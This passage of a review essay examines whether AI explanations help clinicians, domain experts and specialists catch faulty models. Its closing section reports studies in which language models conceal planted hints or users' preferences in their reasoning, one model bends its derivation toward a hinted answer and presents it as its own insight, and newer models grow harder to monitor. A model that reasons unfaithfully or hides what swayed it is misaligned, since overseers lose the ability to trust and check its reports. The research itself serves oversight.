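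Unlike ordinary heatmaps, the explanations in this study compared parts of the image with parts of the model's training images, much as a doctor might think that a fetus looks like a 30-week one they have seen before. Clinicians responded very differently from one another. One clinician's agreement with the model rose from 49% to 98% once the explanations appeared, and another's fell from 97% to 69%. Two agreed with the model every time, with or without explanations, so the explanations could hardly have affected their estimates.

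Some clinicians were less accurate with explanations than without them. Nothing the researchers knew about the participants beforehand, including their experience and views on AI, predicted who would benefit. The study had ten participants, who all went through the stages in the same order, so some of this variation may come from chance or practice. But the variation suggests that the heatmaps in the Michigan trial may have helped some clinicians and misled others, which could explain the small average effect.

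### Did the doctors use the explanations?

Doctors can't use an explanation to spot a bad model if they ignore the explanation. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 86 intensive care doctors each chose doses for 16 cases of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. For each case, they chose a dose of intravenous fluid and a dose of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. They saw no advice, the doses other doctors had prescribed, an AI system's doses, or the AI doses with a simple feature attribution. The AI system was trained by reinforcement learning on the records of 17,083 patients, so its policy raises much the same questions as a trained flight agent's.

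The AI advice changed the doctors' prescriptions, but adding an explanation did not increase its influence. Doctors who saw the AI's suggested dose prescribed fluid at a rate that differed on average by 90 millilitres an hour from the rate prescribed by doctors who had no advice. When they also saw an explanation, the difference was 85 millilitres an hour. Doctors spent about as long on a case with the explanation (83 seconds) as without it (79 seconds), which suggests that they did not study it closely.

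The doctors later rated the explanations' usefulness at only about 2 out of 5, and these ratings did not correlate with how closely they had followed the advice that came with explanations. But in the fetal-age study, the clinicians who found the explanations helpful tended to be those whose estimates improved. The two results do not strictly conflict, because following advice closely is different from making more accurate estimates. The fetal-age result also comes from only ten people.

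Nagendran and colleagues suggest several reasons why the explanations added so little. The AI's recommended dose may already have influenced doctors as much as it could, or the explanations may have been too basic to persuade anyone. After several similar decisions, doctors may have got into the habit of either using the explanations or ignoring them. Some doctors commented that the listed features did not seem physiologically plausible. The experiment could not show whether explanations help doctors reject bad advice, because there is no agreed correct dose for sepsis and the researchers did not deliberately give bad advice.

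Other experiments with intensive care doctors did include unsafe advice. In a simulation described in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, physicians stopped unsafe recommendations more often than safe ones, though not every time. They also looked longer at the recommendations when these were unsafe, but didn't look longer at the explanations. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) tracked doctors' eyes in a similar comparison in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*. According to a summary by Ud Din and colleagues, these doctors also paid no more attention to the explanations when the advice was unsafe.

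The physicians in the simulation seem to have recognised dangerous doses because they knew what a safe dose looks like. That knowledge is a safeguard, but it works only when the advice itself looks wrong, as it did with the malfunctioning tool that controllers caught.

### False explanations of good advice

*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reversed the Michigan trial's design by leaving the AI's advice unchanged and making the explanation false. Eight clinicians, four of them juniors, chose insulin doses for patients with type 2 diabetes. In the main part of the study, with 40 patients, their doses differed from an expert panel's by an average of 1.14 units without AI, 1.01 with the AI's dose, and 0.89 when they also saw an explanation. The improvement from adding the explanation was not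 statistically significant. Their average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 10, was 7.18 without AI, 7.79 with the AI's dose, and 8.49 with the explanation as well.

For another ten cases, the researchers shuffled the explanations so that, for example, one feature's score appeared next to another feature. Experts checked that none of the shuffled explanations happened to make medical sense. The clinicians did not know about the change. The shuffled explanations helped them less than the normal ones had and were sometimes harmful, especially for the junior doctors.

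The false explanations seem to have affected clinicians' decisions, so at least some clinicians did read them. But we cannot tell whether they were fooled, because the researchers measured benefit with a score that combined accuracy and confidence. A junior doctor who believed a false explanation and changed a good dose would lose points. But a doctor could also lose points by recognizing that the explanation was nonsense and becoming less sure of the dose, which is how a careful overseer should react. The researchers could have distinguished these cases by asking the clinicians whether each explanation made sense.

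The normal explanations in this study also raise a problem of their own. The method searches for a set of scores, α, that makes this sum as small as possible (in simplified form):

L(α) = mismatch with the insulin model + Σ λₖ × violation of medical rule k

where λₖ sets how much each rule counts. The first part makes the explanation faithful, and the second makes it plausible to a doctor. When the two pull in different directions, the method gives up some faithfulness for plausibility.

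In one case, a patient's dose before lunch was reduced from 6 units to 3 the day before, and the blood sugar after lunch then rose. In the original explanation, this combination lowered the recommended dose. The researchers considered this medically wrong and added a rule that changed the explanation to show the combination raising the dose. The insulin model itself stayed the same. The original explanation may have been miscalculated, but if the model really did respond to rising blood sugar in the wrong way, the rule would hide this from the doctor.

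After He, Ying and colleagues added all their rules, the share of the experts' own most important factors that appeared in the explanation's top ten rose from 58.6% to 80.6%. They treat this as an improvement, and it probably does make the display easier to use. But it could make the display less informative for a doctor trying to find out whether the model relies on the wrong thing. Zhongshan Hospital in Shanghai began using the system in December 2022.

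### The record in medical imaging

The review by Ud Din and colleagues covers 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of imaging models, mostly heatmaps and other feature attributions. The table gives the results of studies that measured each outcome explicitly:

| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
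| Trust | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Protection against wrong advice | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Most of the studies were small, with a median of 10 clinicians, and the reviewers rated only eight as having a low risk of bias, so the first three rows are less encouraging than they look. Many studies measured understanding by asking clinicians how clear an explanation was, but one of the better studies found that its 27 ophthalmologists often overestimated how well they understood a model's output. Doctors' accuracy is also a weak test if the model is usually right, because an explanation that leads them to follow every prediction will raise their average accuracy.

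The last row is the most relevant to oversight, and it has by far the fewest studies. In one, ten clinicians went along with the AI 86% of the time, although the researchers had deliberately included cases it got wrong. In another, 28 clinicians diagnosed breast cancer less accurately as the explanations became more detailed. Both positive results came from small studies whose explanations were designed to make doctors weigh alternatives, for instance by presenting evidence for and against a diagnosis.

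The reviewers also discuss *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023), but they left it out of their main count because people had made its explanations by hand. In it, 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions about mammograms. Neither heatmaps alone nor heatmaps with numerical details reduced their reliance on wrong suggestions. Unfamiliar images cannot account for this result, because radiologists read images for a living, and neither can a badly calculated explanation, because no algorithm produced the heatmaps.

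Some evidence suggests that explanations do help. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review, describes a study in which clinicians with explanations were better overall at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, clinical geneticists lost a little more confidence after a wrong prediction if they could see which parts of the face it depended on, but the uncertainty was large and confirming the difference would require more participants. Explanations can probably help some doctors with some models, but the evidence doesn't justify relying on a heatmap as a safety check.

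### Why the heatmaps failed

Doctors may miss a model's reliance on the wrong thing because they know little about AI. AuntMinnieEurope reports that 66.7% of participants in the Michigan trial did not know that AI could be systematically biased according to patients' demographics, and only 31.6% had used clinical decision support before. Someone who does not know that a model can use age as a substitute for disease has little reason to check for it. Healthcare Dive reports that the researchers also suggest clinicians may need more training with explanations, and that text might work better than images, which may be a poor way to show what a model is doing.

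But the trial randomly assigned who saw heatmaps, not who knew about bias. Clinicians who already knew about bias may differ from the rest in age, interest or experience, so comparing the two groups would not show whether the knowledge itself made a difference. To test that, researchers would have to teach some participants about bias and not others, or show the same explanations to readers with and without AI training and compare the results.

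People who don't understand an AI system aren't necessarily cautious about it. *Stakeholder perspectives towards diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Kuo, Freethy and colleagues, 2024) reviews 44 studies based on interviews and focus groups. In one, 20 doctors and nurses discussed a sepsis-detection system their hospital used. They did not understand how it differed from conventional software, but were generally willing to trust it.

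Time pressure cannot be the main cause in the Michigan trial, because the clinicians were answering an online survey, not treating patients on a ward. They may have hurried through it anyway, and a busy ward could well make things worse. Researchers would have to vary the time available to measure its effect, and none of the Michigan, sepsis, insulin and fetal-age studies did.

Enthusiasm for AI does not explain much either. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, an AI system wrongly classified some patients as highly sensitive to a drug. Most physicians gave those patients more doses and then judged the drug to be more effective for them, regardless of their attitude to AI or how reliable they thought the system was. Attitude to AI also did not significantly predict how closely the intensive care doctors followed the doses an AI recommended. Wrong advice can therefore influence doctors who are sceptical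 of AI, so choosing sceptical overseers would probably not solve the problem.

The hardest possible cause to test is the limits of heatmaps themselves. In the Michigan example, the highlighted location was enough to expose the model, so clinicians must have misread the heatmap or not used it. If a biased model had relied on something inside the lungs, a clinician could have read the heatmap perfectly and still missed the problem. A trial could separate these causes by using two biased models, one with highlights on the bones and one with highlights on the lungs, and asking clinicians what each prediction was based on before they made a diagnosis. If they named the bones but still followed the model's advice, the problem would be how they used the heatmap. If trained readers could recognize the bias in the first model but not the second, the heatmap itself would be at fault.

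## Why do experts misread explanations, and would AI training cure it?

The Michigan trial left open whether its clinicians missed the fault because they knew too little about AI. Comparing readers of different backgrounds tests this more directly. If this were the main cause, people who know how models work should read the same explanation much better than people who don't. The few studies that make this comparison suggest that background affects how people misread an explanation more than whether they misread it.

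### Mushroom experts and a mushroom model

In *User-centric evaluation of explainability of AI with and for humans*, Bobek, Rak and colleagues (2024) interviewed 39 people about a model that classifies mushrooms as either edible or inedible/poisonous. Thirteen were experts on fungi, including academics, growers and serious amateurs, and most held Polish certificates for identifying mushrooms. The rest were computing students, who were used to analysing data, and social science and humanities students, who mostly were not.

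The model was right 99.97% of the time. All participants saw the same slides about it, which showed summary statistics, feature attribution charts, short rules that were enough to determine a prediction, and counterfactual explanations. They thought aloud while an interviewer asked what they had learned from each slide about distinguishing edible mushrooms from poisonous ones.

Every expert expressed feeling overwhelmed, but far fewer students did. Yet in a questionnaire, the experts described the explanations as rather understandable and only moderately difficult, while the students without a technical background called them rather incomprehensible.

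Unlike any of the students, experts also skipped the slide and talked about the biology and classification of fungi instead, which Bobek and colleagues call "omission". Some could not understand the chart and seem to have fallen back on mycology to compensate. Others refused to interpret it because its contents did not help identify the species, and therefore did not help determine whether a mushroom was poisonous. A lesson in reading charts might help the first group but would not change the minds of the second, who may be right to reject the chart's contents.

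The objection is a good one. All 13 experts said that whether a mushroom is poisonous depends on its species, and species was not among the model's 20 inputs, which describe features such as the cap and stem. The data covered 61,069 specimens from 173 species, an average of 353 each, and many were artificial records generated from a smaller set of real observations. If the researchers divided the specimens at random between training and testing, as is usual, almost every species in the test had also appeared in training. The model could then have scored 99.97% by learning what those 173 species look like. That score is very little evidence of how the model would classify a poisonous species that was not in the data and resembles an edible one, which is the case a mushroom picker should worry about.

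The experts could make this objection without knowing any machine learning, but it is about the data, not what the model did with them. It would apply equally to a model that relied heavily on cap colour and to one that had in effect learned to recognise all 173 species. The experts would have needed to read the charts to find out which kind of model they had.

The interviewers' question may also have encouraged experts to leave things out. They asked what a slide showed about telling mushrooms apart, and "you have to identify the species" correctly answers that question. If they had asked what the model relied on, more of the experts might have kept to what the chart showed.

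The students, by contrast, studied the charts closely and suggested many improvements to the colours, legends and labels, but few of them asked whether the data matched real mushrooms. Skill at reading infographics made no significant difference to how well they interpreted the explanations. Some students trusted the AI so much that they said they would follow it over their own extensive knowledge of mushrooms.

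Bobek and colleagues conclude that neither experts nor students connected the chart to both the model and the mushrooms. The experts related the chart directly to the mushrooms without asking how the model had produced the result, and the students didn't make the connection to the mushrooms. The study had no separate group of mycologists trained in machine learning, so we can't tell from it whether people with both kinds of knowledge would have done better. The researchers also recorded which themes came up in the interviews, but not how many questions about the model people could answer correctly.

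### Faith in unlabelled numbers

Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2024), in *The Who in XAI*, set out to measure what an AI background changes. They compared 96 American undergraduates who were taking an AI course with 83 online workers who had no knowledge of AI or programming, and used a test to check that the groups really differed. Everyone watched videos of three robots crossing a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava to fetch food for stranded space explorers. The same policy, trained by reinforcement learning, controlled all three robots, so their moves were identical. They differed only in what they displayed:

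- The reasoning robot gave a reason in a sentence, for example that it was waiting for a gap between the boulders.
- The announcing robot stated its move, for example "I will stand still."
- The numerical robot showed five numbers without labels. These were the policy's predictions of the total reward to expect after each possible action.

Participants ranked the robots on how understandable, intelligent and friendly each seemed, how confident they were in its ability, and how willing they would be to give it a second chance after a failure. Both groups put the reasoning robot first overall. The AI students found the announcing robot easier to understand than the numerical one but ranked the numerical one as more intelligent. The online workers preferred the announcing robot to the numerical one on every question except intelligence, where they had no significant preference among the three.

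All three robots ran on the same policy, so none was more intelligent than another. Ehsan and colleagues call this unwarranted faith in numbers, and the written comments show that the two groups had different reasons for it. Many AI students took the numbers as a sign that the robot was calculating. One wrote that it "clearly had an algorithm that worked", but admitted not knowing what it would do next. Others expected to use the numbers to find faults, although they could not yet say what the numbers meant. Some of the online workers were impressed because they could not understand the numbers, and one of them considered the numerical robot intelligent for that reason.

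The AI students were more prone to this. Across all five questions, their odds of giving the numerical robot a higher rank were about 2.15 times those of the online workers. The two groups' rankings of this robot did not differ statistically significantly on intelligence alone, so the evidence that AI students were more easily impressed comes mainly from the other questions and the students' comments.

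The students had already taken an exam on reinforcement learning, so they had probably seen such predictions before. But only a small minority worked out that the robot took the action with the highest number, and even fewer guessed that the numbers related to reward. The researchers deliberately left out labels, which would surely have helped. Still, the students' knowledge seems to have raised their expectations of the display more reliably than it helped them read it.

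This verdict is too harsh on the AI students in one respect. The policy used the numbers to choose each move, whereas the sentences came from a separate model that learns to produce plausible reasons. A student was therefore right to think that the numbers revealed more about the robot's choices than the sentences did. The mistake was to treat the numbers as a sign of ability, or to expect them to show why one action scored higher than another.

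The study measured impressions and did not require participants to find a fault. The groups may also have differed in more than their knowledge of AI, and undergraduates on a third-year course are not yet AI specialists. The study is reasonable evidence that a little AI education doesn't make people cautious, but weak evidence about the effects of thorough training.

### How a reader reaches the wrong conclusion

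These studies and those on pilots, controllers and doctors suggest that experts make several separate errors. AI training would probably help with some much more than others.

One error is to read a claim about the model as a claim about the world. Suppose a chart shows that a ring on the stem pushed the model's prediction towards "poisonous". That can be true even if rings have nothing to do with poison. A mycologist who reads it as a claim about mushrooms will see that it is false and may dismiss the chart. But if the chart is faithful to the model, the absurd link between rings and poison is evidence that the model has gone wrong. The rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia was useful because the researchers read it as an accurate description of a badly mistaken model. Training could probably correct this error fairly easily, because the reader has to learn only one distinction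 and already has the knowledge to apply it.

It is harder to stop people from accepting an explanation because it matches their own reasoning. The MAHALO controllers' ratings of understanding seemed to follow a similar pattern. In *Human-centered Explainable AI*, Ehsan and Riedl (2020) describe a case in which people preferred the explanation that was further from the system's actual reasons. They had 60 people explain their moves aloud while playing Frogger, a game in which a frog crosses a road and a river. They then used more than 2,000 of these explanations to train a model to produce similar sentences for an agent that played the game.

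The agent considered only the seven-by-seven grid of squares around the frog. One version of the explaining model received the same grid. Another received the whole screen, so its explanations could mention things the agent had not considered. People who compared the two generally preferred the more detailed explanations, which came from the whole-screen version. They knew nothing about how either version worked, so they could not have known that some of the detail had no bearing on the agent's choice.

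Ehsan and Riedl acknowledge that their method gives up an accurate view of the agent's decision process in return for quick, accessible sentences. A reader with AI training might think to ask where the sentences come from, but would have to get the answer from the designers. Domain experts are probably more prone than beginners to misread such explanations, because they have more reasoning of their own that an explanation could match.

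Experts also use what they know to fill in whatever an explanation leaves out. Ten of the 13 mushroom experts guessed how the model worked, including how it had assigned each specimen to a species. As far as anyone could tell from its output, the model only sorted specimens into two classes, and the experts had added the species step because a mycologist would take it. A pilot who assumes that the drone climbed to avoid the stone does the same. This habit serves experts well with colleagues, who leave out steps they expect the listener to know. AI training can warn people about the habit, but it can't tell them what a particular explanation left out.

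Taking numbers as a sign of intelligence was the only error that seemed worse among people who had studied AI. It could matter in a control room, where an adviser might show a confidence of 97.3% beside each turn. The controller couldn't tell from that figure whether the adviser had responded to the order of arrival or to the direction. The online workers, by contrast, found it reassuring that the announcing robot did what it said it would do, and some took this as a sign that it was working properly. A display that reads "turning the western aircraft" could reassure a controller in the same way, even though it gives no reason for the turn.

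### Feeling that one understands

People are slow to notice these errors because they tend to overestimate how well they understand things. Rozenblit and Keil (2002), in *The misunderstood limits of folk science*, named this the illusion of explanatory depth. Participants rated how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and locks, wrote step-by-step explanations of how some of them worked, and then rated their understanding again. Their ratings fell because trying to explain the devices had shown them how much they didn't know. The illusion was much weaker for facts, procedures and stories. People may not notice that they can't explain a lock until they try, whereas they notice at once if they can't name a country's capital.

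In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) looked for the same illusion in readers of AI explanations. They ran a supervised study with 40 people and an online study with 107. None of the participants had a technical background. They saw feature attributions for individual predictions, calculated with Shapley values, and had to infer how the model behaved in general. They became less confident that they understood it once the researchers tested their understanding.

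A controller is in a similar position. Each chart explains at most one turn, so the controller has to infer the general rule from a series of charts. After seeing 30 charts that all mark closing speed as important, the controller may feel sure they know the rule but be unable to say what the adviser would do in a strong westerly wind.

Nimmo, Constantinides and colleagues (2024), in *User Characteristics in Explainable AI*, compared how well people thought they understood an AI system with how well they actually understood it. They gave 149 members of the public up to 20 minutes with a model that flagged toxic internet comments. The display highlighted the ten most important words in each comment and showed how much each had counted. Participants then rated their understanding from 1 to 5 and answered 12 questions about the system, such as how it made predictions and what it would predict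 from given words. The correlation between the ratings and the scores was 0.014, so participants' ratings did not help predict their scores.

Previous experience with AI did not predict their scores either. Older participants and those more open to new ideas scored somewhat lower, but the other characteristics the researchers tested made no significant difference. The finding about experience is only weak evidence against training, because 95% of participants rated their experience between 1 and 4 on a scale from 0 to 10. It suggests that a little experience with AI does not help, but leaves open whether deeper knowledge would.

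The mushroom experts who felt overwhelmed but still called the slides rather understandable may have been under the same illusion. Some of them could equally have meant that the layout was clear, since questionnaire answers about understanding are often ambiguous in this way.

### AI specialists miss planted faults too

Several experiments between 2020 and 2022 cast doubt on whether AI specialists do well with the same explanation tools, which suggests that ignorance of AI is not the main reason domain experts misread explanations. The experiments tested the heatmaps and charts of their time, so they are better evidence about why people fail than about what specialists can do today.

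In Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, 54 people played the part of quality testers at a company that sells models for recognising dog breeds. The researchers recruited them through a university mailing list, and over 80% reported some experience with machine learning. For each model, the testers saw pictures of dogs, the predicted breeds and heatmaps, and rated from 1 to 5 how ready the model was for sale. One of the models had learned to recognise backgrounds, because in its training pictures every beagle stood in a canyon, every pug on a road, and so on. The average ratings depended on which of three methods had produced the heatmaps:

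| Heatmap method | Sound model | Model that relied on backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3.88 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad (an average of many gradients) | 3.77 | 1.98 |
| Integrated Gradients (a sum of gradients between a blank image and the real one) | 2.81 | 3.05 |

With each method, most testers said the heatmap for the faulty model did not highlight the part of the picture they had expected. But they did not reject this model as firmly as models that named the wrong breed. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the testers relied mainly on the predictions, much as the intensive care doctors recognised unsafe advice by the dose.

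For two of the methods, the averages are more encouraging than this conclusion, since the testers rated the faulty model 1.5 to 1.8 points below the sound one. With Integrated Gradients, however, they rated the faulty model slightly higher. The testers and the models were the same throughout, so whether people became suspicious depended on the heatmap method, which a domain expert would rarely have any say in choosing.

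The testers knew that they were looking for faults, but not which ones. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, made the effect of that knowledge the subject of their next experiment. They recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, and told one group, chosen at random, about possible misleading cues. Everyone then rated dog-breed models from 1 to 5. Some participants saw only predictions. Others also saw heatmaps, the training pictures that had most influenced a prediction, or the results of a concept test, which measures how strongly a model responds to a concept that the user has chosen, such as stripes. The typical (median) ratings of models that relied on a planted cue were:

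| What participants saw | Not told about cues | Told about cues |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| Predictions and heatmaps | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions and influential training pictures | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions and concept test | 3 | 2 |

All three explanations made people without a warning somewhat less willing to recommend the faulty models, but only down to the middle of the scale. A typical participant rejected these models only when given both a warning and the concept test. This makes sense, because a concept test can reveal a cue only if someone thinks to test for it, and the warning gave participants a reason to care about one bar on the chart.

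The explanations themselves were part of the problem. In a separate test without human readers, Adebayo and colleagues trained models to estimate the age of children's bones from hand X-rays. They added a hospital's tag to the images of one age group, so that some models learned to rely on the tag. The heatmaps for these models marked the tag, but when the researchers put it on images for a sound model that didn't rely on it, the heatmaps often marked it there too. A specialist who read such a heatmap perfectly could still have wrongly concluded that a sound model relied on the tag. When the planted cue was a blurred background instead, the heatmaps hardly revealed it, even to someone who knew what to look for.

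*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, more hopefully, that some explanations may be effective for detecting cues that nobody knows about in advance, and proposes a way to compare different kinds of explanation on that task. But even if an explanation contains the necessary information, a person still has to recognise it, and the testers who hesitated when they saw unexpected heatmaps show that people may not.

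Neither experiment by Adebayo's group cleanly tested AI specialists. Of the 200 people in the later one, 30 described themselves as machine-learning researchers and 21 as practitioners, while 52 had no familiarity with the subject. The published results do not separate these groups, so the specialists may have done better than the rest.

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) studied people who build models for a living. They observed 11 data scientists at work and surveyed another 197. The participants used two common tools, one that calculates Shapley values and one that builds readable models like those Caruana and colleagues used for pneumonia. Many participants trusted the tools too much or misused them, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed. Ehsan and colleagues suggest that faith in numbers may be part of the reason, since the tools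 present their results as numbers.

Specialists now have better tools. Ravuru and Srivastava's software, for example, finds and tests cues in text automatically, so the user no longer has to guess the cue or interpret a heatmap. That reduces the need for skill in reading explanations, at least for text. It also suggests that specialists' main advantage over domain experts may be their ability to experiment on the model, more than their skill in reading explanations.

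### What remains of the knowledge gap

A lack of AI training is unlikely to be the only reason domain experts misread explanations, because data scientists made similar mistakes and some heatmaps would have misled anyone. Learning about AI may still help, though. A mycologist who mistakes a chart about a model for one about mushrooms will probably keep doing so until someone points out the difference.

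The experiment with the warning suggests that specific knowledge matters more than general knowledge. A controller could learn from a course on AI that models often rely on shortcuts, but not that the western aircraft always arrived second in the exercises this adviser trained on. The controller would have to learn that from someone who had examined those exercises, and would then know which turns to watch, even without a course.

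How much of the difficulty general AI training would remove is still unclear. Neither the mushroom study nor the robot study randomly assigned people to learn about AI, so something other than AI knowledge may explain the differences between their groups. Neither tested a group with professional expertise in both AI and the subject domain. Such people would have an advantage, because deciding whether a cue is misleading ultimately takes domain expertise, as Adebayo and colleagues note.

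## Is it easier when the system explains itself in words?

Many of the misreadings described so far began with a chart. A pilot has to know what reference a score was measured against, and a mycologist has to realise that a chart describes the model rather than mushrooms. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can instead give their reasons in sentences, using the expert's own vocabulary. Many also write out their working before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought.

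Suppose a language model ran the imaginary adviser that always turns the western aircraft, and the controller read this advice: "Turn the western aircraft, because it will reach the crossing point second." The controller needs no training in machine learning to understand this reason and can check it on the radar, and on a calm day it is true.

But the sentence, like any explanation, can be plausible without being faithful. A language model learns from text in which people give good reasons for what they do, so it could produce this sentence whether it had responded to the order of arrival or to the direction.

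### Planting a hint

Researchers seldom know the true reason for a model's answer, so they plant one. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, did this with 12 open-weight models, whose files anyone can download:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question.
2. It answers the same question again, this time with a hint that points to a wrong answer, for example that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
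3. If the model switches to the hinted answer, Young counts it as influenced.
4. For the influenced answers only, another language model reads the reasoning and judges whether it acknowledges the hint.

The score is the number of influenced answers that acknowledge the hint, divided by the number of influenced answers.

The early results were discouraging. As Young recounts, Miles Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that cues such as an answer attributed to an authority could change models' answers without appearing in their explanations. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested six kinds of hint on models trained to reason at length. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so readers could not assume that a long explanation was complete.

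Young's own scores are higher, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with 69.7% across all 10,276 influenced answers. This is weak evidence of progress, because DeepSeek-R1 also scored higher than before, at 74.8%. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. A second way of judging the same answers gave 82.6% overall, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

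Models acknowledged a hint from a supposedly stolen answer key 79.4% of the time, a professor's opinion 53.9%, and a claim about their own earlier answer 35.5%. These differences matter in a hospital or a control room, where a senior colleague's opinion is a much more likely influence than a stolen answer key.

The user may also see less than the researchers did, because the reasoning and the final answer are separate texts. Young searched both texts for keywords such as "professor" and found them in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Counting keywords is a crude method, but it is unlikely to explain a gap this large by itself.

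The five kinds of written hint swayed about 34% of the answers. If none of the unswayed answers mention the hint, we can estimate from these figures that it swayed about 27% of the final answers that don't mention it. The share is higher if some unswayed answers do mention the hint, perhaps to reject it. Someone who reads only a final answer that doesn't mention the hint should therefore be barely more confident that the hint didn't sway it than someone who has read no explanation at all.

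### Simple cues and hard ones

*CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (Dhoot, Hao and Roe, 2026) reports a similar test on 11 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Each model was tested on 60 questions it could usually answer correctly without help, so it would not follow a hint merely because it was stuck.

Their simple hint gave a wrong answer in a label attached to the question. Their complex hint gave a sum, such as (X + D) mod 4, in which A stands for 0, B for 1 and so on. X is 23 and D is 3, which makes 26, and dividing 26 by 4 leaves a remainder of 2, which stands for C. They measured unfaithfulness as

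Δ = (share of answers that follow the hint without acknowledging it) − (share that pick the same option with no hint)

With simple hints, Δ was above zero for every model, from 0.03 for two open-weight models to 0.38 for GPT-5.5. With complex hints, it fell close to zero for most models, and to 0.05 for GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed complex hints fairly often, but it nearly always showed the calculation. This is probably because a model that can't do a sum in a single step has to write it down, where a reader can see it. The models also tended to write out sums they could have done silently, but they might stop doing so if training penalised them for what they write.

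This is reassuring about elaborate bad reasons but not about shortcuts, which are usually simpler than the rule they replace. The adviser has to compare speeds and distances to work out which aircraft will arrive second, but it can identify the one coming from the west without comparing anything. It could even write out the arrival times correctly and then turn the western aircraft because of its direction, and on a calm day its text would look the same as a sound adviser's.

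Two features of the hint test probably make it easier than the problem a controller faces. First, the hint is in the question, so the model can refer to it, whereas a shortcut learned in training does not appear there. Second, the hinted answers are wrong. Dhoot and colleagues describe one stage in the training of OLMo 3, an open model, when it would rework its derivation until it reached the hinted answer and then present the result as its own insight. A physicist reading such a derivation could look for the false step, but when the advice is right, the derivation need not contain one.

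How a cue reaches the model also matters. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026), the model had to take a side on a question such as a county-board vote on resettling refugees. The cue was a person's preference, such as their political leaning. It appeared either in the user's message or in material that a software tool had fetched, and it was either stated outright or left for the model to infer from emails, notes or browsing history.

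The researchers looked at answers that matched the preference and counted how often the reasoning contained an explicit decision to tailor the answer to it. For all 15 models, this happened less often when the cue came through a tool than when it came in the user's message, and less often when the models had to infer the preference. The gap between the user's message and the tool ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close this gap.

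An AI assistant in a hospital would get much of its information this way. It might read in a patient's notes that a colleague suspects pneumonia, lean towards that diagnosis, and cite only the X-ray in its explanation. A doctor reading that explanation would have no sign that the notes had played a part. This example is an extrapolation, because Gema and colleagues tested opinions, not diagnoses.

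Newer models may reveal less of their reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out the reasoning. OpenAI has also reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If models can do harder sums without writing out the steps, fewer cues will force them to write their reasoning down. Dhoot and colleagues had already found that Claude Opus 4.8 could do most of their multi-digit multiplications without writing anything down, while most of the other models could not.

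### Professionals who read written reasoning

Experiments on doctors have mostly tested AI advice rather than the written explanations that come with it. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a study of physicians in radiology, notes that earlier work mainly measured whether the models' diagnoses were correct and neglected how the explanations influence physicians. The study compares different formats of written explanation. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, cite radiology research in which a model's step-by-step reasoning led to better diagnoses than either its answer alone or no model at all.

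This result is more promising than those of most of the heatmap trials, plausibly because a sentence can name a finding that a radiologist can look for, such as fluid at the base of the left lung, while a heatmap only marks a region. A radiologist who confirms the fluid has good grounds for the diagnosis, even if the model responded to something else. But the radiologist still knows little about how the model will do on the next patient.

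Fluent but wrong reasoning is more worrying, and there is very little evidence about it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, considers it plausible that confident prose makes doctors more likely to defer to a machine, but none of the studies it identified tested this directly. Its clearest figures come from an experiment without written reasoning. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

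| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

A wrong category with no explanation was therefore enough to mislead even very experienced readers more than half the time. Adding a paragraph of reasons might make this worse, because it would sound as if a competent colleague had written it. It might also help, because an expert can check and reject a false statement about the edge of a lesion. Researchers could test this by giving radiologists the same wrong suggestions with and without fluent reasons.

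Testing the effect of correct advice with incorrect explanations would require a different experiment. Truss and colleagues cite research in which people who received such explanations inferred flawed ways of reasoning, which they kept after they stopped working with the AI. An expert who reads incorrect explanations every day might therefore come to understand both the work and the system less well.

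### A language model that explains the chart

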